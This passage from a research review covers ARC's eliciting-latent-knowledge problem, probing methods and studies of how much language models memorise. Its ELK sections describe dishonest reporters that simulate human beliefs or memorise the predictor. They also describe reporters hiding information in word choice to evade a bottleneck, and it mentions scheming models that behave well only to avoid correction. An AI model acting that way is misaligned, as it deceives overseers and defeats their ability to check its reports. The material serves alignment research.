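A penalty on computation time looks more promising. The predictor has already inferred what happened, and the translator can reuse the result, while the human simulator has to make its own inference from the video. But if the predictor has ten trillion variables and each answer depends on a large share of them, reading them also takes a lot of computation. Simulating a person may take less if the training questions require only easy inferences.

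A set of questions that are hard for the simulator and easy for the translator would solve this, but nobody has shown how to construct one. Very hard questions, such as those about the contents of an encrypted message, may be too hard for the predictor as well, in which case the translator gains no advantage. Christiano and colleagues nevertheless considered this approach one of the more hopeful directions.

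Another version penalizes the reporter for all the computation needed to produce the activations it reads. The predictor computes the predicted video last, so a reporter that needs the video gets the largest penalty, and one that reads the diamond's location from earlier activations gets a smaller one. The counterexample is a thief who first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond and decides later whether to steal it. Once the camera is rigged, what people will believe is settled but whether the diamond will be stolen is not, so a reporter can reduce its penalty by answering "safe" at that point.

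### Reporters that compress the predictor

The most ingenious proposal counts the predictor's description as well. A direct translator depends on many details of the predictor, so altering those details would turn its answers into nonsense. A human simulator uses only the predicted video and would work with almost any predictor. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest penalising a reporter R according to the number N(R) of predictors with which it gives plausible answers. Combined with a penalty on length, the cost is

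|R| + log₂ N(R) bits,

where |R| is the reporter's length. The second term is the number of bits needed to pick out the actual predictor from all those that work with R. If a predictor takes 1,000 bits to describe but only eight predictors work with the reporter, three more bits identify it, and the reporter has saved 997 bits. In effect, the parameters of a good translator do double duty, since they both answer questions and help to describe the predictor.

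Without the first term, a dishonest reporter could avoid the penalty by memorising the predictor. It would compare a few activations with its memorised copy, give nonsense if they differed, and simulate a person if they matched. Only one predictor works with such a reporter, so N(R) = 1 and the second term is zero. The memorised copy increases the first term, but only slightly if the predictor has a short description.

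Suppose, again with invented figures, that a direct translator takes 900,000 bits to describe and a human simulator takes 200,000. Suppose also the ideal case, in which the translator completely determines the predictor and the simulator provides no information about it.

| Length of the predictor | Cost with direct translator | Cost with human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 bits | 900,000 | 1,200,000 |
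| 500,000 bits | 900,000 | 700,000 |

A plain complexity penalty would select the human simulator in both rows. Counting the predictor reverses the result in the first row but not in the second, where the predictor is short enough that memorising it adds little complexity.

A predictor can be short and still require a long translation. For example, a few physical laws applied to an enormous number of atoms take little space to write down, but diamonds are hard to identify in the world they produce. A realistic predictor couldn't be very short, because it would also have to describe the initial state of the world, including all its information about human psychology. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this makes the method work, because a human simulator helps compress the information about people just as well as a translator does, but they leave the question open.

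When the predictor is simple, it may be possible to compress the translator instead. The reporter could store a few facts about diamonds, such as that they are rare, hard and sparkly, rather than a complete test for them, and search the predictor for something that fits those facts. Other human knowledge about diamonds would then serve as a check. But a search for anything that fits human beliefs may well find a simulation of those beliefs. The method needs a short rule that excludes human simulators, and it isn't clear that one exists.

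### The 2022 prize

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then invited others to try. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* required entries to survive all the known counterexamples at once. In particular, they had to work when translation is arbitrarily complex, the human model is simpler than the predictor, and the predictor has an even shorter description despite its size. ARC's *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. ARC awarded a prize when it needed a new assumption to defeat a proposal, and it had a counterexample for each main family of entries.

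One family of proposals compresses the predictor's state until it holds enough information to answer many questions but not to reconstruct the video. A human simulator would then lack the information it needs. In a counterexample from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the compressor itself simulates the human. It works out which worlds a person would consider possible after seeing the video, and encodes only the answers that person would give. This code preserves human mistakes, and it is shorter than an honest one because it can discard everything the predictor knows that means nothing to people. It may take too much computation to produce. ARC expected that in practice the best compressor would translate directly in some places and imitate people in others.

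Most of the prizes in the largest family went to variants of the idea that a reporter's answers should be useful to another AI. Victoria Krakovna, Varma and Kumar proposed a version with a "knowledge bottleneck", in which the part of the system that predicts the video has to get its information from the reporter's answers to questions in ordinary language. If the reporter only simulates a person, its answers leave out whatever the person would have missed, and the predictions get worse. Good predictions would therefore require honest answers, as long as some training cases take more than human understanding to predict.

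The method is weak because answers can carry information besides their meaning. The reporter could use word choice as a secret code, or the predicting part could ask what the input was. Varma and Kumar propose penalties for long, high-entropy or unnatural answers, and acknowledge that these may make the predictions worse. When a commenter doubted that hidden codes have a simple remedy, the reply was that an entropy penalty would discourage arbitrary variations in wording but would not solve the general problem. Alignment Research Center gives a harder case, in which the reporter encodes information in plausible answers about things the video does not settle, such as events on the far side of the moon. The video may also leave unsettled whether tampering has occurred.

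Another proposal is to train a series of reporters for increasingly powerful predictors and penalise only the difference between each reporter and the next. The first predictor may be simple enough that the shortest reporter is honest, and small updates might then keep later reporters honest. But a later predictor may model the world in an entirely new way. Even if the new model has little influence at first, translating it requires a long addition to the reporter, and simulating people for that part may be shorter. The reporter could then be honest about some facts and not others, depending on how the predictor happens to represent them.

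### Surprise accounting

Christiano and colleagues were most excited about examining why a reporter's answers are consistent. A direct translator's answers keep the diamond in the same place from one minute to the next because the predictor represents it as staying there, whereas a human simulator gives the same answers because it has searched for a story that people would find coherent. If researchers could identify these reasons, they could reject the human simulator even though its answers were just as consistent.

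That requires a way to measure how well an explanation accounts for a network's behaviour. Jacob Hilton proposed one in June 2024, in Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. He starts from the difficulty of proving anything about a large network, since a proof must rule out every possible interaction between its parts. A heuristic explanation instead assumes that there is no hidden pattern until someone points one out, much as mathematicians estimate that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros. Surprise accounting measures its quality in bits:

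total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the fact given the explanation.

The first term counts the coincidences we must accept for the explanation to hold, and the second is the code length of the fact given those coincidences.

Hilton applies this to a small circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. Its two halves receive the same inputs, and a final gate combines their outputs. The circuit looks random, yet it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible input combinations.

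| What the explanation points out | Surprise of explanation | Surprise of fact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
| The final gate is OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 bits |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

Without an explanation, each TRUE carries one bit of surprise, the same as a fair coin landing heads. An OR gate outputs TRUE unless both of its inputs are FALSE, so it outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs. Stating that the last gate is OR rather than AND takes one bit and reduces the surprise of each TRUE to log₂(1/0.75), or 0.415 bits.

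The NOT gates in the two halves also match up in a regular way, which takes 15 bits to state. This makes the halves slightly more likely to disagree than by chance and raises the probability of TRUE to 0.78125, but the total barely improves. It takes seven more bits to state that every AND in one half corresponds to an OR in the other. Together, these patterns make one half the exact negation of the other, so one of them is always TRUE and nothing surprising remains.

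The sum resembles a two-part code, but its author says it differs from MDL in purpose. Given the 256 inputs and outputs, MDL would replace the circuit with one that always outputs TRUE. Surprise accounting takes the circuit as given and is used to explain why it behaves as it does. This is more useful for a reporter, because a shorter substitute with the same answers would not show how the original reached them.

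The number of bits still depends on the reference class, meaning the set of circuits to compare this one with, and the method does not settle which class to use. Hilton's figures assume one in which AND and OR are equally likely. If 90% of the circuits ended in an OR gate, noticing that this one did would take only 0.15 bits. The method is meant to allow other reference classes, combinations of them, and even subjective ones that correspond to no exact probability distribution. As a result, much of the accounting remains informal, and it shares the weakness that Grünwald found in two-part codes.

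Hilton hopes that gradient descent, the method used to train networks, could also find explanations with low total surprise during training. A commenter on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* objects that surprise accounting measures how good an existing interpretation is but doesn't show how to find one. Explaining a reporter also doesn't make it honest. A complete explanation of a human simulator might have very low surprise, but researchers would still have to use it to recognise the simulation.

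### The programme in 2025 and 2026

ARC's work has since moved towards estimating what networks do. A visitor's account, *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), describes ELK as philosophically sensible but hard to translate into experiments on current models. ARC's research is now organised around the matching sampling principle, the conjecture that, for random networks of any given design, a method that works from the weights can estimate average behaviour at least as well as running the network on sample inputs. ARC reports in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that it has such a method for simple networks with random weights, and that the method is more efficient than sampling.

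Trained networks are harder because their weights are not random. The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) current best guess is that an estimator should receive their structure in compressed form. This idea draws on Kolmogorov complexity and on sophistication, a related measure that separates structure from noise. But ARC says it does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example. It has mostly paused work on detecting when a network produces a good-looking output for the wrong reasons, the application closest to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

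In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, argues that an explanation has to take some facts as given, such as that "Obama" often follows "Barack". If it can also take as given that a model behaves well whenever people ask it to, it may miss a deception. The discussion of his essay raises a related problem for description length. If training already roughly favors simple models, it need not eliminate a model that schemes, meaning one that behaves well only to avoid correction.

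In a 2026 reply, ARC sets the bolder goal of explaining all of a network's computation, with an explanation about as large as the network itself and only facts about the input data taken as given. ARC prefers the simplest such facts. It would accept that "Obama" follows "Barack", but not that a particular model always behaves well, because that claim is about as complicated as the model. Description length would then also help decide what an explanation may assume. The approach has not been tested on networks trained on real data.

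Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes two bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding those explanations for neural networks is feasible, which he gives less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems far beyond human ability make its work obsolete. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will know within six to twelve months.

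## Measuring representations with probes

Real networks pose a more basic difficulty than the hypothetical predictors in these thought experiments, because a probe can be highly accurate without revealing much about the network. The probe that separated true answers from false ones in LLaMA-7B learned from thousands of labelled examples, and some of its accuracy may have come from those labels rather than from the network. Researchers first studied this problem closely in grammar, where they had hundreds of thousands of labels.

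### Why accuracy misleads

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018. ELMo represents each word in three layers, of which layer 0 represents the word alone and layers 1 and 2 also take in the rest of the sentence. The probes had to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as "plural noun".

Hewitt and Liang then built a control task. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might be tagged as an adverb in every sentence. Because the tags don't follow any rule of grammar, a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's tag.

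A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% accuracy on the real tags and 92.8% on the arbitrary ones. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, it did slightly better with arbitrary labels (93.0%) than with real ones (92.3%). Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity, and they recommend probes with high selectivity. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and only 71.2% on the arbitrary ones. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units also increased selectivity, but dropout, the most popular way to keep probes simple, did not reliably increase it.

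Probes can also score well on untrained networks, because the activations still depend on which words are in the sentence. With enough labels, a probe can learn grammar from these activations. When Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above layer 0 with random ones, a probe on layer 1 still tagged 95.7% of words correctly, compared with 97.8% for the trained weights.

Earlier researchers had widened such gaps by using smaller probes or fewer training examples, but they had to choose how small or how few. Voita and Titov's method, MDL probing, includes both factors in the score by giving a longer code to a probe that needs many weights or many examples.

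### The probe as a compressor

Voita and Titov computed the prequential code in eleven blocks. The first block covered 0.1% of the training set, and each later block roughly doubled the share sent so far. The training set has 950,028 tagged words, so the first block has about 950 tags. With 45 possible tags, each takes log₂ 45 ≈ 5.5 bits, or about 5,200 bits for the block. Ten successive probes then encode the other ten blocks.

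The variational code uses a different kind of probe, which learns a distribution over its weights and is trained to minimise the code length itself. The distribution agreed in advance for these weights favours values of zero, so training removes hidden units that add more bits to the code than they save. The size of the finished probe is therefore also a result.

The table gives Voita and Titov's results for a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. In each pair, the first figure is for real tags and the second for arbitrary ones.

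| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Prequential code (kilobits) | Variational code (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 | 163 / 267 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 | 85 / 470 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 | 103 / 612 |

The uniform code would need about 5,100 kilobits. On layer 0, the probe predicted the arbitrary tags more accurately than the real ones, because layer 0 identifies the word and an arbitrary tag depends only on the word. But the arbitrary tags took far more bits to encode. On layer 1, variational training also produced a larger probe for the arbitrary tags, keeping 272 and 260 units in the two hidden layers, compared with 55 and 35 for the real tags.

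This comparison is less informative about ELMo than it looks, because much of the extra code length comes from the tags themselves. In a language with 10,000 words and 45 equally likely tags, a list of arbitrary tags would take about 55,000 bits to send, no matter how good the representation is. The comparison shows that the code is longer when the tags follow no rule, but not that code length measures what the network contributes.

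Comparing a model with trained weights to one with random weights is a better test because the labels stay the same. Voita and Titov made this comparison on seven tasks, using a slightly different probe. The figures here are for layer 1, with trained weights first and random weights second.

| Task | Accuracy (%) | Prequential code (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.8 / 95.7 | 192 / 294 |
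| Type of phrase | 86.4 / 77.6 | 570 / 1,081 |
| Grammatical dependency | 94.0 / 90.3 | 74 / 106 |
| Named entities | 95.0 / 93.5 | 27 / 35 |
| Who did what to whom | 91.9 / 84.4 | 212 / 365 |
| Whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 92.9 / 90.7 | 51 / 65 |
| Relation between two nouns | 75.2 / 69.1 | 8.8 / 11.8 |

Random weights lengthened the code by 27% to 90%. But part of the contrast with accuracy depends on whether accuracy is reported as the share of correct or incorrect answers. For parts of speech, the error rate almost doubled, from 2.2% to 4.3%, while the code grew by about half. In one exception to the pattern, the layer 2 variational code for whether two phrases refer to the same thing was longer with trained weights (56.8 kilobits) than with random ones (54.3), although the trained weights gave a shorter prequential code and higher accuracy.

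Only the total code length is worth comparing, because a short description of the probe is not a good sign by itself. *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (2020) split the code into a part for the probe and a part for the labels, and the probe's part was generally shortest for untrained networks. The probe could learn almost nothing from them, so there was little to describe.

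### How stable the rankings were

The better argument for code length is that it varies less with the choice of probe. Voita and Titov repeated the tagging experiment using ten probes with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. On layer 0, eight of the probes were more accurate on the arbitrary tags than on the real ones, but all ten gave a shorter code for the real tags. The prequential code for real tags ranged from 87 to 96 kilobits on layer 1, from 107 to 116 on layer 2 and from 163 to 173 on layer 0, so the layers' ranges did not overlap.

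The random seed also affected accuracy. Layer 1 was more accurate than layer 2 with one seed (97.48% to 97.31%) and less accurate with another (97.38% to 97.48%). Ranking the layers by code length gave the same order for all five seeds.

Accuracy may be good enough for some purposes. In *The Rediscovery Hypothesis*, Nikoulina, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2021) used ordinary probes to compare representations of equal size, arguing that whatever the probe itself learns should affect each representation equally. They note that earlier work on models trained on different amounts of data found the same trends with ordinary probes as with MDL probes.

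In all ten of their settings, Voita and Titov used small neural networks of the same general type and the same 950,028 labels.

### How many labels, and for which probe

In *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) plot a probe's loss on new examples against the number of labels it has learned from. The prequential code length is the area under this curve up to n labels. If the curves for two representations cross, which one has the shorter code can depend on n.

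They illustrate this with a label that depends on whether the number of 1s in certain positions of a string is odd or even. One representation is the whole string, and the other is a single bit that usually equals the label. Suppose the string has 100 digits and the single bit is wrong 10% of the time. Encoding the labels from the single bit then takes about 0.47 bits per label, however many labels there are. Encoding them from the string takes up to 100 bits in total while the learner works out which positions count, and no more after that. The single bit therefore gives the shorter code for 100 labels (47 bits against about 100), but the string gives the shorter code for 1,000 labels (about 100 bits against 469).

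The same thing happened with ELMo. On 461 part-of-speech tags, layer 0 had the shortest code, at 885 nats, compared with 1,009 for layer 1 and 1,018 for layer 2. On 474,838 tags, layer 0 had by far the longest code, at about 92,400 nats, and layer 1 had the shortest, at about 52,600.

Whitney and colleagues propose fixing the quality of the probe in advance instead of the number of labels. Their surplus description length counts only the loss above a chosen tolerance ε:

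SDL(ε) = Σ max(0, L(i) − ε),

where L(i) is the expected loss on new examples after training on i labels, and the sum runs over i = 1, 2, 3 and so on without end. It measures the cost of learning a probe that is good enough. Once the loss has fallen to ε for good, further labels add nothing.

In the earlier example, where the probes on A and B both end at 0.2 bits per label, a tolerance of 0.2 gives a surplus of 130 bits for A and 230 for B. These figures stay the same as more labels are added, while the full code lengths keep growing. With 461 tags and a tolerance of 0.1 nats, the method gives only lower bounds for ELMo's layers, which is the right result when there is too little data to rank them. With 474,838 tags, it gives a surplus of 2,765 nats for layer 1 and 7,070 for layer 2, but layer 0 hasn't reached the tolerance.

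Surplus description length requires choosing a loss threshold, ε. If ε is lower than any probe can reach, the measure is infinite. Excess description length avoids this choice by subtracting the trained model's expected loss instead. Surplus description length also depends on the type of probe and how it learns, as Whitney and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest averaging over several learning algorithms, but leave that to future work.

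Despite their objection, the ordinary code length is still a valid measure for a given number of labels, n, and somebody who will only ever have 461 labels may well want it. But the objection does mean that any claim that one layer holds more grammar than another has to include the number of labels used.

### Content or ease of extraction

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues raise a more radical objection in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020). They studied BERT, another language model from 2018. Its activations almost certainly preserve the whole sentence, so they have the same mutual information with the grammatical labels as the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues argue that if probing means measuring information, the result is known in advance, and researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train because it gives the closest estimate.

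They also reject the idea behind control tasks. The ideal solution to the control task is a lookup table, so preferring selective probes means preferring probes that are bad at memorising. Yet memorising words is a large part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) adds that the control task does not necessarily isolate the probe's contribution, since a representation may encode what the task requires. The paper's probing method reached 74.5% on arbitrary tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the study, but the study's other tests suggested the opposite.

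Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector whatever the context. Each English part-of-speech tag had 3.61 bits of uncertainty, which a probe on BERT reduced to 0.23 bits and a probe on fastText to 0.39. But in six of eleven languages, BERT did only as well as fastText or worse. With perfect probes BERT could not do worse, because a probe could recover the word from BERT's activations and look up its fastText vector. Real probes had too little data to learn to do this. The experiment therefore partly measured how hard the information was to extract, and Pimentel and colleagues end by urging the field to define "ease of extraction" properly. A follow-up, *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021), allows for limited data and finds that with very few examples, BERT's large representations can make a learner predict worse than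 if it ignored the input.

Code length, like V-information, is one way to define how easily information can be extracted from a representation. If we accept this, we can no longer claim that a probe measures how much grammar a network contains. This matters less for facts about the world, because a probe can learn English grammar from its labels but can't learn the capital of Australia from labels on statements about other countries. If the probe correctly classifies new statements about Australia as true or false, and their wording doesn't reveal the answer, the information must have come from the network.

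### Readable and used

A network may not use a property even when a probe can easily read it from the network's representations. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested this on BERT by removing a property from the representations and checking whether the model got worse at predicting words.

1. Train a linear classifier to read the property, such as part of speech, from the activations of the last layer.
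2. Delete the directions in the activations that the classifier relies on.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and repeat until no linear classifier does noticeably better than always choosing the commonest label.
4. Pass the altered activations to the part of BERT that predicts words, and measure its accuracy.
5. As a control, delete the same number of random directions from the original activations.

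Removing information about part of speech, coarsely divided into 12 tags, lowered word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while deleting random directions lowered it only to 89.7%. A probe could identify the beginnings of phrases with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always giving the more common answer, but removing that information left word prediction accuracy at 94.2%, marginally above the original 94.0%. These scores are high because the input included the word to be predicted. When the researchers hid that word, as in BERT's training, removing information about the beginnings or ends of phrases lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 points.

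Across the six properties they studied, Elazar and colleagues found no significant correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from removing a property. Six properties are too few to rule out a correlation, but one clear exception is enough to show that a model doesn't necessarily use a property that a probe can read. The same limit applies to code length, which also depends only on how well a probe can learn the labels.

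The removal step turned out to be crude. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three grammatical properties. For two of them, the original method lowered accuracy less than deleting the same number of random directions, so the drop was not evidence that the model used the property. Two newer methods delete only about one direction per label. Removing the 12 coarse part-of-speech tags with these methods lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 86.9% or 90.2%, depending on the method, while random deletions barely changed it. The model does use parts of speech, but apparently much less than the original results suggested.

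They did not retest phrase boundaries, but excessive removal can't explain the original result, because deleting too much should have done more harm. More likely, BERT uses phrase boundaries in earlier layers or in a form that no linear classifier can detect.

Training can make a property easier to read from a model's representations while discouraging the model from using it. Some models judge whether one sentence follows from another by counting shared words, and some training methods are meant to reduce their reliance on such cues. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) used MDL probes to measure these cues in the representations and reported that the methods made the cues more accessible.

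How easily a property can be extracted does bear on whether a model uses it, though. According to *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023), earlier work by Lovering and colleagues showed that one can predict how much a property will influence a fine-tuned model from how extractable it was after pretraining and how much evidence for it the fine-tuning data contained. A short code may therefore be a better guide to what a model will readily learn to use than to what it uses now.

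### From grammar to truth

Researchers still use MDL probes, mostly to study properties of language. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) applies the prequential code to the features that make up speech sounds, and *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) applies it to gender. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) comes closer to studying model behaviour. It uses the code to test whether explanations that highlight parts of the input help to predict how a model uses the text it receives. The paper appeared in a journal in 2026 and is also a chapter of Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

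Control tasks are still used, sometimes in a stricter form. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes activations from a model's written reasoning to predict whether copying them into another run will recover the right answer. Copying succeeds more often from early positions in the reasoning, so a probe could score well just by detecting the position. To rule this out, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. All 50 real probes in the main analysis did better than their controls.

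As of December 2026, no published study appears to measure truth or belief with the code length of a probe, though the literature is large and one may exist. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) instead tests whether truth probes work on new kinds of statements and whether altering the activations changes the model's behaviour. *Believe It or Not* (2025) uses truth probes to measure whether models believe false facts that researchers have trained into them.

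Code lengths could add to results like those of Choo, Song and colleagues (2026). *Structured but Silent* used probes on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to predict whether a user's request needed outside information, whether it needed further processing and whether it would change something in the outside world. The probes got all three labels right for 92.5% to 94.8% of the requests. When asked directly, the models got all three right for only 54% to 69%.

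The probes had learned from 1,600 labelled requests and the models had seen only four examples, so the probes' higher accuracy may not be evidence of knowledge that the models fail to state. A classifier that used only the words and letter sequences of the requests, with no language model, got 86% right, which also beats every model's own answers. The activations did improve accuracy, especially for requests with misleading wording, where the probes scored around 60% and the text classifiers less than 40%. Prequential codes for the probe and the text classifier would show how many labels each needed before it could predict the rest, and so how much of the probe's success to credit to the model.

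### What a short probe code supports

As an invented example, suppose a probe on a trained model encodes 1,000 balanced true/false labels in 330 bits, while the same procedure needs 950 bits with an untrained network of the same design and 900 with the text alone. We could then conclude that pretraining made the difference between these true and false statements much easier to learn, for this kind of probe and about this many labels. If the text alone had needed only 350 bits, the probe would give little reason to think the model had contributed anything.

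Calling the property "truth" requires more evidence. If every statement in the set is either true and widely believed or false and widely doubted, a probe for popular belief gives the same code length, just as the two reporters in the diamond vault fit the training labels equally well. Statements where popular belief is wrong, such as the one about menstrual cycles, can distinguish truth from popular belief.

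To show that the model knows the answer in the sense of relying on it, researchers would have to remove the property from the activations, as Elazar and colleagues did with grammar, and check whether the model's answers change.

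## Counting stored facts and stated facts

A probe tests for one property at a time. To measure how much a model stores in total, researchers usually train it on invented facts drawn at random, because they know exactly how much information those facts contain. They can't calculate this for real facts, because nobody knows how much of one fact a model could guess from others.

### Two bits per parameter

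Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, treat a piece of knowledge as a tuple of name, attribute and value, such as (Anya, birthday, 2 October 1996). They generated short biographies for up to 20 million imaginary people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. The employer determines the city of work, but they drew everything else at random from fixed lists, including 300 universities and 263 employers. Together with a random pronoun, this gives about 2.1 × 10¹⁴ possible combinations, so one person's details take log₂(2.1 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 47.6 bits. For a million people with names from a pool of 160 million, recording which names occur adds about log₂ 160 ≈ 7.3 bits per person.

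Allen-Zhu and Li then measured each model's loss on the names and values alone, since the stock phrases around them are not facts. A counting argument turns this loss into a lower bound on storage. Suppose that, with the trained model's help, each person's details still take 7.6 bits to encode. The weights plus 7.6 bits per person are then enough to reconstruct all the details. But the details are random, so no code can average less than 47.6 bits per person, and the weights must supply at least the other 40. Dividing the total by the number of parameters P gives the capacity ratio

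R = N × [(log₂ N₀ − name loss) + (log₂ S₀ − value loss)] / P,

where N is the number of people, N₀ the number of possible names, S₀ the number of possible combinations of details, and both losses are in bits.

Models of many sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter after training on each fact 1,000 times. At that rate, a model with seven billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain combined. Models stored less under other training conditions.

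| Condition | Capacity |
|---|---|
| 1,000 exposures to each fact | 2 bits per parameter |
| The same, with weights rounded to 8 bits | 2 bits per parameter |
| The same, with weights rounded to 4 bits | 0.7 bits per parameter |
| 100 exposures to each fact | 1 bit per parameter |
| 100 exposures, with seven eighths of the training text junk | 20 times lower than without junk |
| The same, with a special token before each useful passage | 2 times lower than without junk |

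The results with junk are the most relevant to real models, whose training text comes largely from the web. The special token, like a domain name at the top of a page, can help the model learn which sources are worth storing. Repeating the useful facts more often also helps. With junk and 1,000 exposures to the useful facts, capacity was only 1.3 times lower than with 100 exposures and no junk.

### Memorisation as saved code length

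With ordinary text, a model may predict a passage well because it has memorised the passage or because it has learned patterns that make the passage predictable. A model that correctly completes "2¹⁰⁰ =" may have seen the answer or may have calculated it. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, separate the two by means of a reference model, which stands for general knowledge of the kind of data in question. The memorised part of a text x is the code length that the trained model saves relative to the reference:

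memorised bits = log₂ max{p_model(x), p_ref(x)} − log₂ p_ref(x).

Taking the maximum means the code uses whichever model gives the text the higher probability, so the result is never negative. If a passage takes 100 bits to encode with the reference model and 60 with the trained one, the trained model has memorised 40 bits of it. Any other information it has about the passage counts as generalisation.

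Morris and colleagues measured capacity by training models on random data, which ruled out generalisation. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained exactly 64 × 11 = 704 bits. As the datasets grew, the total memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Averages for individual models ranged from 2.9 to 3.9. Storing the weights with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the overall average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

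An experiment in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) shows the effect of the reference. A LoRA adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers train while the model's original weights stay fixed. Training an adapter for Qwen2.5-0.5B on the largest set of random sequences reduced the code length of unseen sequences from 1,068 bits to about 840. The adapter had learned to expect random tokens rather than ordinary language. But no training sequence fell below 704 bits, the length under the true distribution, so the measure counted no memorisation.

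Nobody knows the true distribution of real text, so Morris and colleagues used a model trained on far more text as the reference. The number of memorised bits depends on that choice. Their trained models could complete some training passages word for word even when the dataset was very large, but they completed unseen passages at almost exactly the same rate, so these successes were evidence of generalisation.

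### Why the figures differ

The two studies differ in so many ways that neither can explain the gap between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter. One plausible reason is that a model trained on biographies must also learn English sentences, which uses parameters but adds nothing to the count. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because models trained without sentences had a similar limit. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained models on bare triples of subject, relation and object, showing each one up to 40,000 times. On datasets of at least 1,560 facts, the models still stored only 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter.

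The form of the task may matter more. A model has to memorise every token in the random sequences, but it has to predict only one token in each triple. Song and Ye also had their models predict one random label per input in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), and measured only 0.785 bits per parameter. But they used a different network design and training procedure, so this comparison cannot settle the matter either.

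The number of bits stored per parameter also depends on which parameters are counted. The largest dataset in Basareh and colleagues' study had 49,920 facts, or about 700,000 bits. The smallest network that memorised it had about 321,000 parameters, 99% of them in the embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Excluding the table, as many studies of model size do, would give about 150 bits per parameter, far more than a parameter can physically hold.

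Each of these figures is a lower bound on capacity, since better training might have found weights that store more. For example, when Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and batch size, their models needed many more parameters for the same facts. This makes the figures unreliable as constants for other uses. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses factual capacity to estimate the size of models whose developers keep it secret. Measured values range from 0.8 to 3.6 bits per parameter, so such an estimate could be wrong by a factor of four unless researchers calibrate it on similar models of known size.

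### Which comes first

Morris and colleagues concluded that models memorise until their capacity is full and only then begin to generalise. Song and Ye found exceptions when they trained small networks to divide numbers modulo a prime. Judging by their estimated capacity, some of these networks could have memorised the whole training set, yet they solved unseen problems as soon as they fitted the training examples. Larger networks, which memorise a given dataset more quickly, memorised first, so Song and Ye suggest that the order depends largely on which process is faster.

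Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, measured both processes in bits over the course of training. They invented a language with 60 words in six categories of ten. In every six-word sentence, words from five categories appear in a fixed order, with a word from the sixth at either the beginning or the end. Encoding a sentence takes 6 × log₂ 60 ≈ 35.4 bits for someone who knows only the vocabulary, and 1 + 6 × log₂ 10 ≈ 20.9 bits for someone who also knows the grammar. Any further reduction must come from remembering which sentences were in the training set. It can't exceed one bit per sentence, because half of all the possible five-word combinations were in that set.

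In all three models, the code lengths of training sentences and unseen sentences at first fell together towards 20.9 bits. In the two larger models, the code length of training sentences later fell below 20.9 bits, while that of unseen sentences kept rising. These models had thus learned the grammar early, and memorising the training sentences then made them worse at using it.

Wang and colleagues present this as a challenge to the order that Morris and colleagues describe, but they followed models over time on one dataset, whereas Morris and colleagues compared models after long training on datasets of different sizes. A model could learn general patterns first and still contain mostly memorised detail after long training on a small dataset.

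### Compressing the weights

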